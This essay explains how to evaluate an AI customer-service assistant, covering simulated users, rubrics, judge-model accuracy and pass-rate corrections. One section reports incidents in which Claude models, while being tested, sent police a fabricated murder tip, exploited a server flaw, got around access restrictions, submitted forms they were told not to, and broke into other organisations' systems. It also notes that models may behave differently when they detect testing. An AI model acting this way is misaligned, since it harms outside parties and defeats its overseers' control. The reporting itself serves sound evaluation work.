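A second language model can play the customer instead. It receives a description of what the customer wants and knows, and writes each message in response to the candidate's last one, so the simulated customer can accept the $54, argue about the fee or change their mind. The team can run thousands of these conversations cheaply, but they are useful only if the model behaves enough like a real customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two comparisons from 2026 use the customer-service tasks of τ-bench.

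In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 of these tasks. The same agent, GPT-5.2, served them all. It succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. About half of GPT-4o's messages (49%) were polite, compared with 15% of the people's. Simulated customers often gave a name, an email address and an order number in the first message, whereas people tended to give less and let the agent ask. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, while the models were more likely to suggest trying something else.

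Using a more capable model does not reliably fix this. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's general ability and how realistically it played a customer. They also rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. In a small trial on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more realistic, but its overall match with people got worse.

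Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 retail tasks according to how often an agent built on GPT-4o had completed them in five runs with a simulated customer, then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent completed 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% at the tasks it had completed in three of the five. Some of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably chance, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about one time in six, and there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

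The choice of model to simulate the customer also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. If the shop upgrades its simulated customer between testing the current version and testing the candidate, it could mistake the effect of that upgrade for an improvement in the assistant.

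A simulated customer may also represent some people better than others. In the same study, the simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% of those with the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A shop that tested with only one kind of simulated customer would not have seen that its assistant was serving some customers much worse.

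*SimulatorArena* is more favourable and concludes that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for real ones. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a simulator could exaggerate the success of two assistants and still rank them correctly. The shop needs only the ranking to choose between the candidate and the current version.

But the ranking can also be wrong if the two versions differ in how they handle something the simulated customer never does. Suppose some real customers write only "kettle's no good", and the old opening question gets them to say they want a replacement lid. That question would seem unnecessary if the simulated customer stated the whole request at once. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing versions broadly with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

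### Having people talk to the candidate

Human testers can react to what the candidate says and do things that nobody thought to put in a simulator's instructions. Testing with them is slow and expensive, though, and they differ from real customers. A tester who plays the owner of a $60 kettle loses nothing if the refund is wrong, and somebody who is paid to complete a conversation has little reason to abandon it halfway. The second difference matters more to the shop because the candidate is meant to reduce the number of customers who give up, and this kind of test can't really show whether it does.

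Results also depend on who does the testing. Zhou and colleagues caution that their participants came from one mostly English-speaking American population. Many teams also do internal testing, in which staff and experts use the candidate freely and judge it without a fixed score. These testers may well find faults that no test case covers, but they know how the product works, so they are unlikely to misunderstand it the way a new customer would.

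### From a pass rate to real use

A pass rate describes how one candidate behaved on particular cases, with a particular simulated customer and set of graders. If the mix of cases differs from the mix of real conversations, the shop can correct for it. Suppose 30 of the shop's 50 cases are about refunds and 20 are about delivery, and the candidate passes 80% of the first group and 95% of the second. Its pass rate on the suite is 86%. If only a tenth of real conversations are about refunds and the rest are about delivery, a better estimate uses those shares instead:

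$$\sum_k q_k p_k = 0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 93.5\%$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of real conversations of kind $k$, which the shop can take from its logs, and $p_k$ is the pass rate for that kind. Weighting can't account for kinds of conversation missing from the suite or show how customers will react. The estimate is also only right if the refund cases in the suite are about as hard as real refund requests.

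Contamination can make pass rates too high. If a test case was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Public benchmarks are the most at risk. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as their agent partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench. When they used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the success rate was 75.9%, but they couldn't tell whether this was because the model was more capable or because the tasks were in its training data.

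The shop's own cases are safer if it keeps them private, but a developer can still make the results misleading. If the developer edits the system prompt until all 50 cases pass, perhaps pasting one in as an example, the pass rate rises whether or not customers get better service. Setting some cases aside and running them only before a launch decision gives a fairer result.

Unrealistic prompts can also inflate the score. Questions that a model generates from the shop's policy page will probably use the policy's own words, such as "restocking fee". A customer is more likely to ask why they got $54 back, which makes the right passage harder to find. Some recent models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

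### When a test reaches the real world

Prompt-level tests have no live users, but they can still affect people outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.

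In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the page's form to send the police an invented tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

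The tip went to spam and no investigator saw it. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28 or alert the police until October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate test in which a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

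More serious incidents had come to light that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having a model search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which the search had missed.

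Limiting what the assistant can reach during a test is safer than listing everything it must not do. The shop's refund tool can write to a copy of the database, and its email tool can store messages without sending them. But these stand-ins may work more reliably than the real tools. If the real payment service sometimes times out after it has already paid, an assistant that tries again will refund the kettle twice. The shop will catch this in a test only if the stand-in times out too.

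## Who decides what counts as a good answer?

The kettle's owner should get $54 back because the shop's policy sets a 10% fee. Most of what makes an answer good isn't covered by a rule like that, so somebody has to decide whether the assistant should suggest an exchange before offering a refund, how much of the policy it should explain, and when it should transfer the customer to a person.

### Where criteria come from

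Product requirements usually come first. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret differently how the assistant should handle unusual cases, and that writing test cases resolves the ambiguity. A team that doesn't write test cases until the product is live has to infer what success means from what the product already does.

The law can override the shop's requirements. In the European Union, someone who buys online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery and get the full price back, minus any value the goods lost because the customer handled them more than was needed to inspect them. If the kettle's owner lives in France, a flat 10% fee is probably unlawful, and a test case that requires a $54 refund would mark a wrong answer as correct.

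The company that makes the model may also publish a statement of how it should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, covers, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when the developer's and the user's conflict. A shop that builds on an OpenAI model can borrow criteria from it, such as not flattering or misleading users, but the spec doesn't cover the shop's own policies, such as restocking fees.

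Experts and users look for different things in an answer. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for answers to questions in those two fields. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian set thresholds of less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One model wrote a criterion that required a detailed assessment of the added sugar, but gave no figure for how much is too much.

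The models' criteria mostly restated the question. Such criteria may be enough to check that an answer covers what the user asked. The models were from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer ones might do better.

Users' complaints add criteria that few people would think to put in a specification. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, dislike it when it tells them it is time to go to sleep, or finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. The team ranks such complaints by priority and builds tests for them one by one.

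### Error analysis on ten conversations

Criteria can also come from the assistant's own mistakes, through error analysis: the same reading and sorting of logged conversations that supplies test cases. Suppose somebody at the shop reads ten conversations about refunds and writes down the first thing that went wrong in each. (These ten are invented.)

| | What the customer wanted | First thing that went wrong |
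|---|---|---|
| 1 | To return an unopened pan | Nothing |
| 2 | To return an opened kettle | Offered the full $60, with no fee |
| 3 | A refund for a cracked bowl | Asked for an order number the customer had already given |
| 4 | To return an opened toaster | Quoted a 15% fee |
| 5 | To return a gift | Passed the case to a person without explaining why |
| 6 | To know whether a refund had gone through | Could not check, because it has no tool for tracking payments |
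| 7 | To return knives after the deadline | Nothing: it refused politely and correctly |
| 8 | To return an opened blender | Left out the fee |
| 9 | A refund for a missing lid | Asked for an order number the customer had already given |
| 10 | To return one pan from a set | Passed the case to a person without the order details |

Several things can go wrong in one conversation. In the fourth conversation, the customer disputed the 15%, the assistant apologised and quoted 12%, and the customer left. The hamel.dev guide recommends concentrating on the first failure because early mistakes often cause later ones. It also advises against working out causes at this stage because doing so slows the reader down.

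Next, the reader groups the notes and counts them. Three conversations have the wrong fee, two have a repeated question, two have a bad handover to staff, one needs a missing tool, and two have no fault. Ten conversations give only a very rough estimate of how common each fault is. If three out of ten have a fault, the true rate could be between about 7% and 65%, whereas 30 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 21% and 40%.

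Some of these faults don't need a test yet. If the system prompt has the assistant open every conversation by asking for the order number, the team can change that line, and the payment tool is a job for an engineer. The guide suggests making such repairs first and building tests for the failures that persist. Here, that might leave two criteria:

- If the customer has opened the item and is within the return period, the assistant offers the price less 10%.
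- If the assistant passes a case to a person, it tells the customer why and includes the order number and the request.

A program can check the first criterion, but the second needs a person or a judge model to decide whether the explanation is adequate. How often a failure occurs should not be the only reason for choosing a criterion, because a refund on a stranger's order would deserve a test even if it happened once in a thousand conversations.

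Someone who knows the subject can sometimes find a much simpler criterion. The blog essay *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) describes how Teresa Torres tested an AI coach for people learning to interview customers. The coach sometimes suggested questions that were too general, such as one about a typical morning routine. Torres knew that such questions almost always contain words like "usually" or "typically", so a short program could look for those words, with no need for a judge model. It caught nearly everything a human reviewer caught, with almost no false alarms.

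### Criteria that change during grading

People seem to learn what they want partly by grading, so criteria written beforehand may be incomplete. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern among nine practitioners who use language models in real products. They graded a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets.

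The participants used a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggested pass/fail criteria that they could edit. They then gave individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Meanwhile, EvalGen wrote several checks for each criterion, some as programs and some as prompts for a judge model, and kept the check that best matched their grades. The participants thought aloud throughout the sessions, which lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

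Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. One of the two had also given bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

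The study had only nine participants and one task, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. It also doesn't show whether drift improves the criteria. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

To study this, Szymanski and colleagues had experts, lay users and models write criteria twice, first from the question alone and then after reading three answers. Some of the later criteria were clearly useful. After one answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. But the dietitians also wrote an average of 4.2 criteria each about readability after reading the answers, having written none before. All three groups began to require features that the answers already had.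 Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the new criteria may suit those three answers better than they suit users in general.

They therefore recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, as teachers write a marking scheme before reading the essays. hamel.dev recommends reading the output first, because reviewers working from a list overlook problems that aren't on it. Its example is a refund assistant that passes cases to staff exactly as the policy requires. Only someone who reads the conversations would notice that this frustrates customers.

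Neither source tested which order produces the better rubric. The shop could first write the criteria that don't depend on the assistant's output, such as the fee and the identity check, and add criteria for tone and level of detail after somebody has read some conversations. If the criteria change partway through grading, the shop needs to regrade the earlier conversations.

There is a similar disagreement about "eval-driven development", though the two positions are closer than they appear. Girme and colleagues recommend it, but they want errors in real outputs to determine the tests. The site hamel.dev generally advises against writing tests for errors that the team has only imagined, except to check fixed rules, such as never mentioning a competitor.

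A person may grade the same thing differently on another day, even when the criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two sessions, usually a few weeks apart, without telling them that one idea would appear in both. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably.

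Zhang and colleagues describe this as drift, but it may be mostly inconsistency. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. Either way, a shift like this can mislead a team that grades the current version in March and the candidate in April. In the same study, the researchers tuned an AI system to the first round's ratings, and its ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. That was a smaller rise than the repeated idea's, even though the repeated idea hadn't changed. The shop can avoid the problem by grading both versions in the same session, in random order.

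### Pass or fail, and other forms of rubric

hamel.dev prefers pass/fail grades to five-point scales. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and a grader who is unsure can retreat to the middle of the scale. But a pass/fail grade hides partial progress. If a reply needs a 4 to pass, a candidate that lifts fifty replies from 1 to 3 appears to have achieved nothing. The guide's solution is to split the quality into several pass/fail checks, so that a reply might contain four of the five facts it should.

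It also argues that five-point scales need larger samples to detect a difference. This is right if the extra points are mostly noise. If graders use the scale consistently, though, reducing it to pass/fail loses information, and the team will usually need more cases. Consistent grading takes work. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring with language models, points out that a scale needs rules for what answers with the same score have in common and how they differ from answers with other scores. The shop can grade a refund amount as right or wrong, but a scale might be worth the effort for judging how clear an explanation is.

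The team also has to choose between one overall score and separate scores for each criterion. EvalGen collected a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each output, but several participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind and wanted to grade one at a time. Girme and colleagues advise using three to five well-calibrated judge models, each for one aspect of quality, rather than 20 or 30 noisy ones.

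A single number makes a launch decision easier, and hamel.dev suggests using the share of cases that pass every check. This number can be hard to interpret on its own. If five checks each pass 95% of cases, the combined rate is 95% when all the failures fall on the same cases and 75% when they all fall on different ones. A weighted average has a worse problem, because a pleasant tone can offset a wrong refund. As an alternative, the guide suggests reporting one combined rate for failures that should block a release and another for failures the team can tolerate.

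All these methods grade one reply at a time, but in a pairwise comparison the grader sees replies from both versions and picks the better one. This is useful when people can recognise a better answer but can't define it, and the team doesn't have to describe each level of quality. Of 15 practitioners in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), seven preferred to grade replies individually and four preferred pairs. Those who liked individual grading felt it gave them more control, while some who preferred pairs found detailed rubrics more complicated to write.

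A pairwise winner can still be a bad answer. If the correct refund for the kettle is $54 and the two versions offer $60 and $57, the grader can pick $57, but both are wrong. Pairwise grading also takes many more comparisons as versions are added. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool that offers both methods, compares every pair, so $n$ versions need $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons on each test case, or 190 for twenty versions. The order of the replies can also affect the result. On software tasks, the model judges in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) often changed their verdict when the two replies swapped places. Girme and colleagues suggest regularly asking a product manager both which output is better and what is wrong with it.

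Finally, a rubric can be the same for every conversation or specific to each case. A fixed rubric takes less work to write, and the team can apply it to live conversations for which nobody has written a test case. But it can't specify that this customer should get $54. For HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. These criteria allow much more specific grading, but writing them takes a lot of expert time.

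Specific criteria are also useless if the grader doesn't apply them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper from September 2026, describes a test in which researchers reversed the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations without changing the answers. The judge model should have reversed its verdicts too, but it kept them 83% of the time for one model's answers and 68% for another's. The shop probably needs both kinds of rubric: a fixed rule that the assistant never announces a refund it hasn't made, and a separate refund amount for each case.

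### When experts disagree

Suppose two of the shop's support staff separately grade the same fifty conversations and disagree about eight. An agreement statistic can show how often they differ, but not why. In five of the eight, the assistant offered a $54 refund without mentioning the fee. The rubric requires the assistant to explain the refund clearly, and the graders interpreted "clearly" differently.

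This rubric is too vague. The hamel.dev guide advises graders to discuss which part of the rubric caused the disagreement, add a rule or an example that settles it, and regrade the affected conversations. Here, they could add a rule that the reply must state the fee. A simplified rubric from Girme and colleagues shows how specific the rules can be. It is for grading the readability of explanations of Airbnb listings, and among other things it rules out exclamation marks, the internal term "listing", and phrases such as "aquatic amenities" for a pool.

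In the other three conversations, the customer missed the return deadline by two days because they were in hospital. The assistant refused the refund, as the policy requires. One grader passed the reply, and the other thought a decent shop would make an exception. They agreed about what the assistant did and what the policy requires, so clearer wording won't help. The person responsible for the refund policy should decide, and then put the decision in both the policy and the rubric. If it's only in the rubric, the graders will judge the assistant by a rule that isn't in its policy.

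A vague rubric can also hide a difference in what people want. Everyone in the study by Shankar and colleagues had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One participant wanted the model to ignore names in hashtags, while another wanted it to turn "#Nike" into "Nike". The software gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag symbol and suited only the second participant. Better wording would have exposed the difference, but which behavior is right depends on what the product is for.

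Girme et al. and hamel.dev both recommend naming one person to make the final decision. The hamel.dev guide suggests, for example, a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. This makes grading faster and more consistent, but it also builds that person's blind spots into the standard. In Szymanski et al.'s study, one mathematics teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a lay user wanted to be walked through the solution from the beginning. A mathematics expert can't settle that disagreement alone, because it depends partly on whether the product is meant to teach or to help people finish their homework.

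According to the guide, companies working across several subjects or cultures may need more than one grader. When graders disagree, a majority vote would give a single verdict, but it would hide the fact that some users will probably dislike the answer. Some criteria may be better left broad. Szymanski and colleagues found that participants occasionally did this on purpose, to mark a point that people should discuss.

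### Is daily use enough?

Some people argue that a team that uses its own product every day doesn't need formal criteria, and their favourite example is Claude Code. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who write the hamel.dev guide, disagree in Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*. According to the episode notes, the "no evals" view of Claude Code is misleading, and using your own product isn't enough for most AI products. Husain and Shankar sell a course on testing, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

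Anthropic's account of how it developed Claude Code partly supports both sides. The team began by making quick changes based on feedback from staff and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then for more complex ones such as writing needlessly elaborate code.

The team still relies heavily on internal testing, but the process Wu describes in Willison's interview is less informal than legend has it. A new feature goes to Anthropic's staff and some early customers first, and it has to reach a set number of active users and level of continued use before everyone gets it. Wu also admits to having missed the appeal of a feature that lets people control a session on their computer from their phone, but it became popular anyway. Even someone who works on the product and uses it every day can misjudge what other users want.

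Programming assistants are also unusually easy to test this way. Steve points out that the engineers who build them also use them, and that checking whether code works takes little effort. Doctors, by contrast, do not try out a clinical tool between patients. The kitchenware shop's staff rarely need a refund from their own shop, so they would learn little from daily use about how the assistant handles one.

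Critics of formal tests have a good point about how teams use them. Steve came across people who had run test suites for a year without the results ever changing anything they did. O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need* argues that a product needs checks during development, signals from real customers and a way to turn problems into improvements. One of its writers, Kiriti Badam, doubts that any test suite can cover all the ways customers will use a product. Shankar replies that many opponents did their testing badly and then stopped trusting it. She and Badam may not disagree much, since he objects to relying on such tests alone.

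van der Maden (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners and concluded that informal "vibe checks", in which people simply look at outputs and judge whether they seem right, are a necessary adaptation to language models rather than bad method. But some teams gathered results and could not turn them into improvements. It seems reasonable to begin informally and write down a criterion when a problem keeps returning, or when a second person starts grading. To find out whether its criteria are any use, the shop can follow a suggestion of Steve's: deliberately bring back an old fault, such as the missing restocking fee, and see whether the score falls.

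## When can a model be trusted to grade the answers?

If the shop runs its 50 test cases ten times on each of the two versions, somebody has to grade 1,000 conversations. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work for every change to the prompt. A judge model can do it in minutes, but its mistakes don't average out as it grades more conversations.

### What a judge model reads and returns

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains instructions, a rubric and the output to grade. For the shop's rule about handovers, the instructions would tell the model to read one conversation in which the assistant passed the case to a person, and the rubric would list what a good handover includes. The prompt might then give a few graded examples, followed by the conversation itself. The model writes a sentence of explanation and the word "pass" or "fail", and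 ordinary software counts the passes.

hamel.dev recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, because a judge that looks for many at once is hard to bring into line with human graders. It also recommends leaving out any part of the conversation that the judge doesn't need. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence for a verdict. A person can then grade those conversations.

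A program is a better grader than a model for anything it can check exactly. For example, it can check whether the kettle refund in the database is $54, and nobody needs to compare its verdicts with human ones to trust it. A person is better than a model while the criteria are unsettled, when a verdict takes expert knowledge, or when one wrong verdict could have very serious consequences.

People can also find faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A judge model scored test conversations on whether the assistant understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic release check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

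The judge had flagged many such problems in its written comments. In a set of 220 conversations, it described a fault in the order confirmation or the shopping cart in 114 comments. The rubric had no category for either, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The release check didn't use the judge's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. The zero therefore reflects how the company connected its software more than what a judge model can detect. In one test conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A rubric with a line about allergies, or a program that compares the cart with the customer's allergies, might have caught a mistake there.

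### How often the judge is right

To find out how good a judge is, people grade a sample of replies and the team compares the verdicts. Two rates describe the result. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad replies that it fails. (hamel.dev uses "positive" for a reply with an error, so its true positive rate is the specificity here.)

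Suppose people at the shop grade 200 replies and find 180 good and 20 bad:

| | Good, according to people | Bad, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 171 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 8 |

The judge agrees with people on 179 of the 200 replies, or 89.5%, slightly less than the 90% it would score by passing every reply. It correctly passes 171 of the 180 good replies (95% sensitivity) but catches only 8 of the 20 bad ones (40% specificity). Raw agreement is still high because so few of the replies are bad.

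Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. People pass 90% of the replies and the judge passes 91.5%, so by chance both would pass $0.9 \times 0.915$ of them and both would fail $0.1 \times 0.085$, for a total of 83.2%. Kappa is $(0.895 - 0.832)/(1 - 0.832)$, or about 0.38. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that passes everything. Kappa is a useful warning, but it combines both kinds of mistake in one number, so the shop should also look at sensitivity and specificity.

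Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on a public set of comparisons between two answers. For every judge, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. An agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of this gap probably arises because they left comparisons that people had called a tie out of the raw agreement, but apparently not out of kappa. With no ties, two graders who agree 85% of the time and each prefer the first answer half the time have a kappa of 0.70.

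hamel.dev advises labelling 100 to 200 replies for each kind of failure. The team can put a few of them in the judge's prompt as examples and use about half of the rest to improve the prompt. It keeps the remainder for one final test, ideally with 30 to 50 replies of each kind. Even that gives only a rough estimate. If the judge catches 36 of 40 bad replies, its specificity could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

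### Nubank's judges

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes model judges at the bank Nubank. The judges graded an assistant that helps customers whose new card hasn't arrived, and Nubank used the scores to decide which versions weren't worth an A/B test. Three analysts who knew the business labelled each conversation and wrote down their reasons, and the majority label was treated as correct.

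The engineers began with short prompts that they wrote by hand for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. A program then improved the prompts over about 500 rounds. In each round, a stronger model read some of the judge's mistakes together with the analysts' reasons and proposed a revision. The accuracy figures come from conversations that the program had not used:

| What the judge checks | Always guessing the commoner label | First prompt | Optimised prompt |
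|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant failed to reissue a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Whether it collected the address properly | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Whether it checked the delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Whether its replies were concise | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The first prompt for the address check did worse than guessing, mostly because it left out rules that the analysts took for granted. The judge gave failing grades to conversations in which nobody needed a new card or the customer had confirmed the address on file. The optimised prompt covers these cases and is about 80 lines long instead of 12.

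The judges still gave the wrong verdict on 11% to 27% of conversations. The best accuracy, 89% on the address check, comes from a final test that used only 30% of the 90 labelled conversations. The judge was right on 24 of those 27, which is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from 72% to 96%. Gupta and colleagues report a margin of error of zero, but that covers only repeated runs of the judge on the same conversations.

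How well the models agreed with one another as judges also depended on the prompt. With the first prompt for the reissue check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0.00, because GPT-4.1-mini gave every conversation the same label. With the optimised prompt, their kappa rose to 0.745, and the kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. This suggests that the new prompt was much clearer, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since GPT-4.1-mini still disagreed with the analysts 18% of the time on the same check.

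Judges can agree and still be wrong, because models that read the same prompt can misread it in the same way. If two judges agree on 97% of replies and one is wrong on 18% of them, the other must be wrong on at least 15%, and mostly on the same replies. Adding judges to a panel does little to correct mistakes that they all make.

### Correcting a pass rate

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the shop can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Let $p$ be the share of replies that are really good. The judge passes most of the good replies and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

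$$\text{observed} = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and passes 1,171 of the current version's 2,000 replies, or 58.55%. The corrected pass rate is $(0.5855 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.5355/0.85$, or 63%.

A model judge's mistakes can make the measured pass rate too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that correctly passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and correctly fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity). If a version's true pass rate is below 75%, this judge overstates it, because the bad replies it passes outnumber the good replies it fails. It understates any rate above 75%.

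The corrected figure is only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If they come from a random sample of 200 labelled replies, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of error of about 5.1 points either way for the 63%. Running the judge on any number of extra replies would reduce this only to about 4.4 points. The judge still helps, because taking the pass rate straight from the 200 human labels would give a margin of about 6.7 points. By their calculation, a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad replies has to be right at least 85% of the time before this correction can give a smaller margin than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on a public set of chatbot comparisons was good enough.

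### How a judge can reverse a comparison

The shop mainly wants to know whether the candidate is better than the current version, so it might hope that the judge's mistakes cancel out. This works if the judge is equally accurate on both. Let the true pass rates be $p_0$ for the current version and $p_1$ for the candidate. Subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves

$$\text{observed difference} = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0)$$

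With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge shrinks every difference to 85% of its true size, so a gain of 2.0 points is measured as 1.7. The shop needs more test cases to detect the smaller difference, but any judge that is better than chance will get the direction right on average.

The judge may not be equally accurate on both, though. Suppose the people who wrote its rubric had only ever seen replies in which the assistant asks why the customer wants a refund. The judge might then fail some of the candidate's good replies for being abrupt. If $Se_0$ and $Sp_0$ apply to the current version and $Se_1$ and $Sp_1$ to the candidate, the same subtraction gives

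$$(Se_0 + Sp_0 - 1)(p_1 - p_0) + (Se_1 - Se_0)\,p_1 - (Sp_1 - Sp_0)(1 - p_1)$$

The last two terms have nothing to do with whether the candidate is better. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out an example with the same judge. The candidate's true pass rate is 65%, a gain of 2.0 points, and the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the candidate's replies than on the current version's. The specificity is the same for both. In percentage points, the observed difference is

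$$0.85 \times 2.0 - 3 \times 0.65 = 1.70 - 1.95 = -0.25$$

A real improvement looks like a small loss. More test cases would only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. With a million cases for each version, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.39 to −0.11 points, which excludes the true gain. If the shop knew only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differed by at most three points between the versions, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

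Much larger reversals occur with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models grade answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

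Correcting the results with one shared set of error rates made them worse, increasing the estimated gap to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other. The formula divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, so any mismatch in the error rates has a large effect when that number is small. These were relatively small models on difficult questions, and a narrow pass/fail check on a refund should be more reliable. But even on mathematics questions, where the judges' error rates were more similar for the two models and the models were nearly tied, the uncorrected scores showed a false gap of about four points.

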